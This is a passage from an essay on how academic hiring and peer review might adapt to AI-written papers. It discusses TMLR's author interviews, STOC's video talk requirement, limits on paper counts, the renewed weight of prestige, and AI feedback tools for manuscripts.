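The second half of the theorists' proposal addresses a different weakness of publication lists, that they no longer show what a candidate understands. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that he would normally have rejected without review and invited their authors to talk to him, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Authors talked to him about seven of the papers, and for three of those they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah rejected all ten papers.

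He had chosen papers that were already likely to fail, so the trial can't show how common such authors are, but it does show that a short conversation can expose them without any attempt to detect AI. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announced that from January 2027 an automated system will interview some authors before reviewers see their papers. Fortnow suggested that an AI interviewer could also check how well job candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, but expected departments to feel queasy about this.

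An interview rewards the skill that Ana and Ben lose by using AI. If Ben alone uses AI and a limit on papers cuts his chance only to 65%, he still benefits from using it. But if the committee also questions both candidates, and Ben's weaker answers lower his chance by another 10 percentage points, to 55%, he does better by abstaining. The interview would not deter somebody who used AI and then worked through the result until she understood it, but there is little reason to deter her.

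It could, however, put non-native speakers at a new disadvantage. AI can't speak for them in an interview, and many of the researchers Amano and colleagues surveyed already avoided giving talks in English. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute talk by an author who is visible on screen, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The instructions state that reviewers will ignore production quality, but not that they will ignore accents or hesitant English. A reviewer may find it hard to tell whether a speaker is struggling with the proof or with the language.

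A recording is easier for an author than a live interview, because the author can rehearse, use AI to prepare the slides and start again after a mistake. Any author can present, and STOC considers requests for exceptions by email. A hiring committee could let candidates answer technical questions in writing or through an interpreter. These arrangements take time, but would help the committee judge more fairly what a candidate understands.

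*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes removing fluent prose from peer review. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. AI models would check the experimental record in the appendix, and human reviewers would decide whether the work was worth pursuing. This would reduce the penalty for weak English, though the brief would still have to persuade its readers. A committee that wanted to know whether the authors understood the work would still have to ask them.

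### The return of prestige

Counting papers is crude, but it gives a candidate from an unknown university a way to be noticed. If committees stop counting, they may rely more on the fame of a candidate's supervisor and institution. Kusumegi and colleagues feared that journal editors would do the same once good prose stopped being a useful sign of quality.

Reading is also slow. If 200 applicants each submitted three papers, a committee that spent half an hour on each of the 600 papers would need 300 hours, so most committees would probably draw up a shortlist first, using a quicker method. When Fortnow headed a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone always read it.

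Recommendation letters are an obvious shortcut, but Fortnow notes that many now seem to be AI-generated, and that even before AI, writers tended to be as positive as they could without lying. Personal contacts are another shortcut. His co-authored blog, Computational Complexity (2026), advised people seeking jobs that autumn to approach professors they know at the departments they want to join. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a student whose supervisor knows nobody there.

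Some of the new rules make reputation more visible. STOC's reviewers will see authors' names, and TMLR will relax anonymity so that authors can release public tools with their papers. Both changes have practical reasons, and it is reasonable to ask authors to stand behind their work. But a reviewer with twice as many papers as before may well give a famous author the benefit of the doubt. ICLR keeps authors anonymous during review but holds them responsible by naming them afterwards, even if it rejects the paper.

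A committee could take similar precautions, such as reading one anonymized paper from each applicant before any letters. Fortnow thinks AI would read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially those from universities the professors know less about. That might help unknown candidates, unless the AI had learned the same preference for famous institutions.

### Better papers with AI

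A limit on papers removes the reward for quantity, but AI can still improve the three papers that count. ICLR (2026) offered its authors free access to a Google tool that comments on manuscripts before submission. In an earlier trial at STOC, 85% of participants said the tool's feedback had made their paper clearer. At another conference, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google helped run these programmes and the figures are self-reported, but authors can check for themselves whether a gap in a proof is real.

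If such help makes Ben's best three papers much stronger than Ana's, his chance could stay above 60% despite the limit, and she would still have to use AI to compete. The competition would at least produce better papers instead of more of them. Ana might also lose much less than 10 in skill, because she could accept corrections from a tool like this without letting it do her research. Free access for everybody also answers part of Fortnow's worry that committees may end up rewarding candidates for having more expensive models.

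Some reforms could increase the pressure to use AI. TMLR says it will expect each project to be much more ambitious than one or two years ago, because AI can now do much of the methodological work. It will treat research as a class project if a few generic prompts could produce it. This should discourage mass production of papers, but a doctoral student who does the methodological work herself to learn it will find the new standard harder to meet.

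In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss what their field should reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving credit for good questions, clear explanations and meaningful partial progress, even when an AI-generated result overlaps with it. A postdoc who had made meaningful progress on a problem would then get credit for it even if AI solved the problem first. The report also recommends that mathematicians preserve ways to contribute that do not depend on AI tools. A department that followed this advice would have to value some work that AI could have done faster, because of what the candidate learned by doing it.
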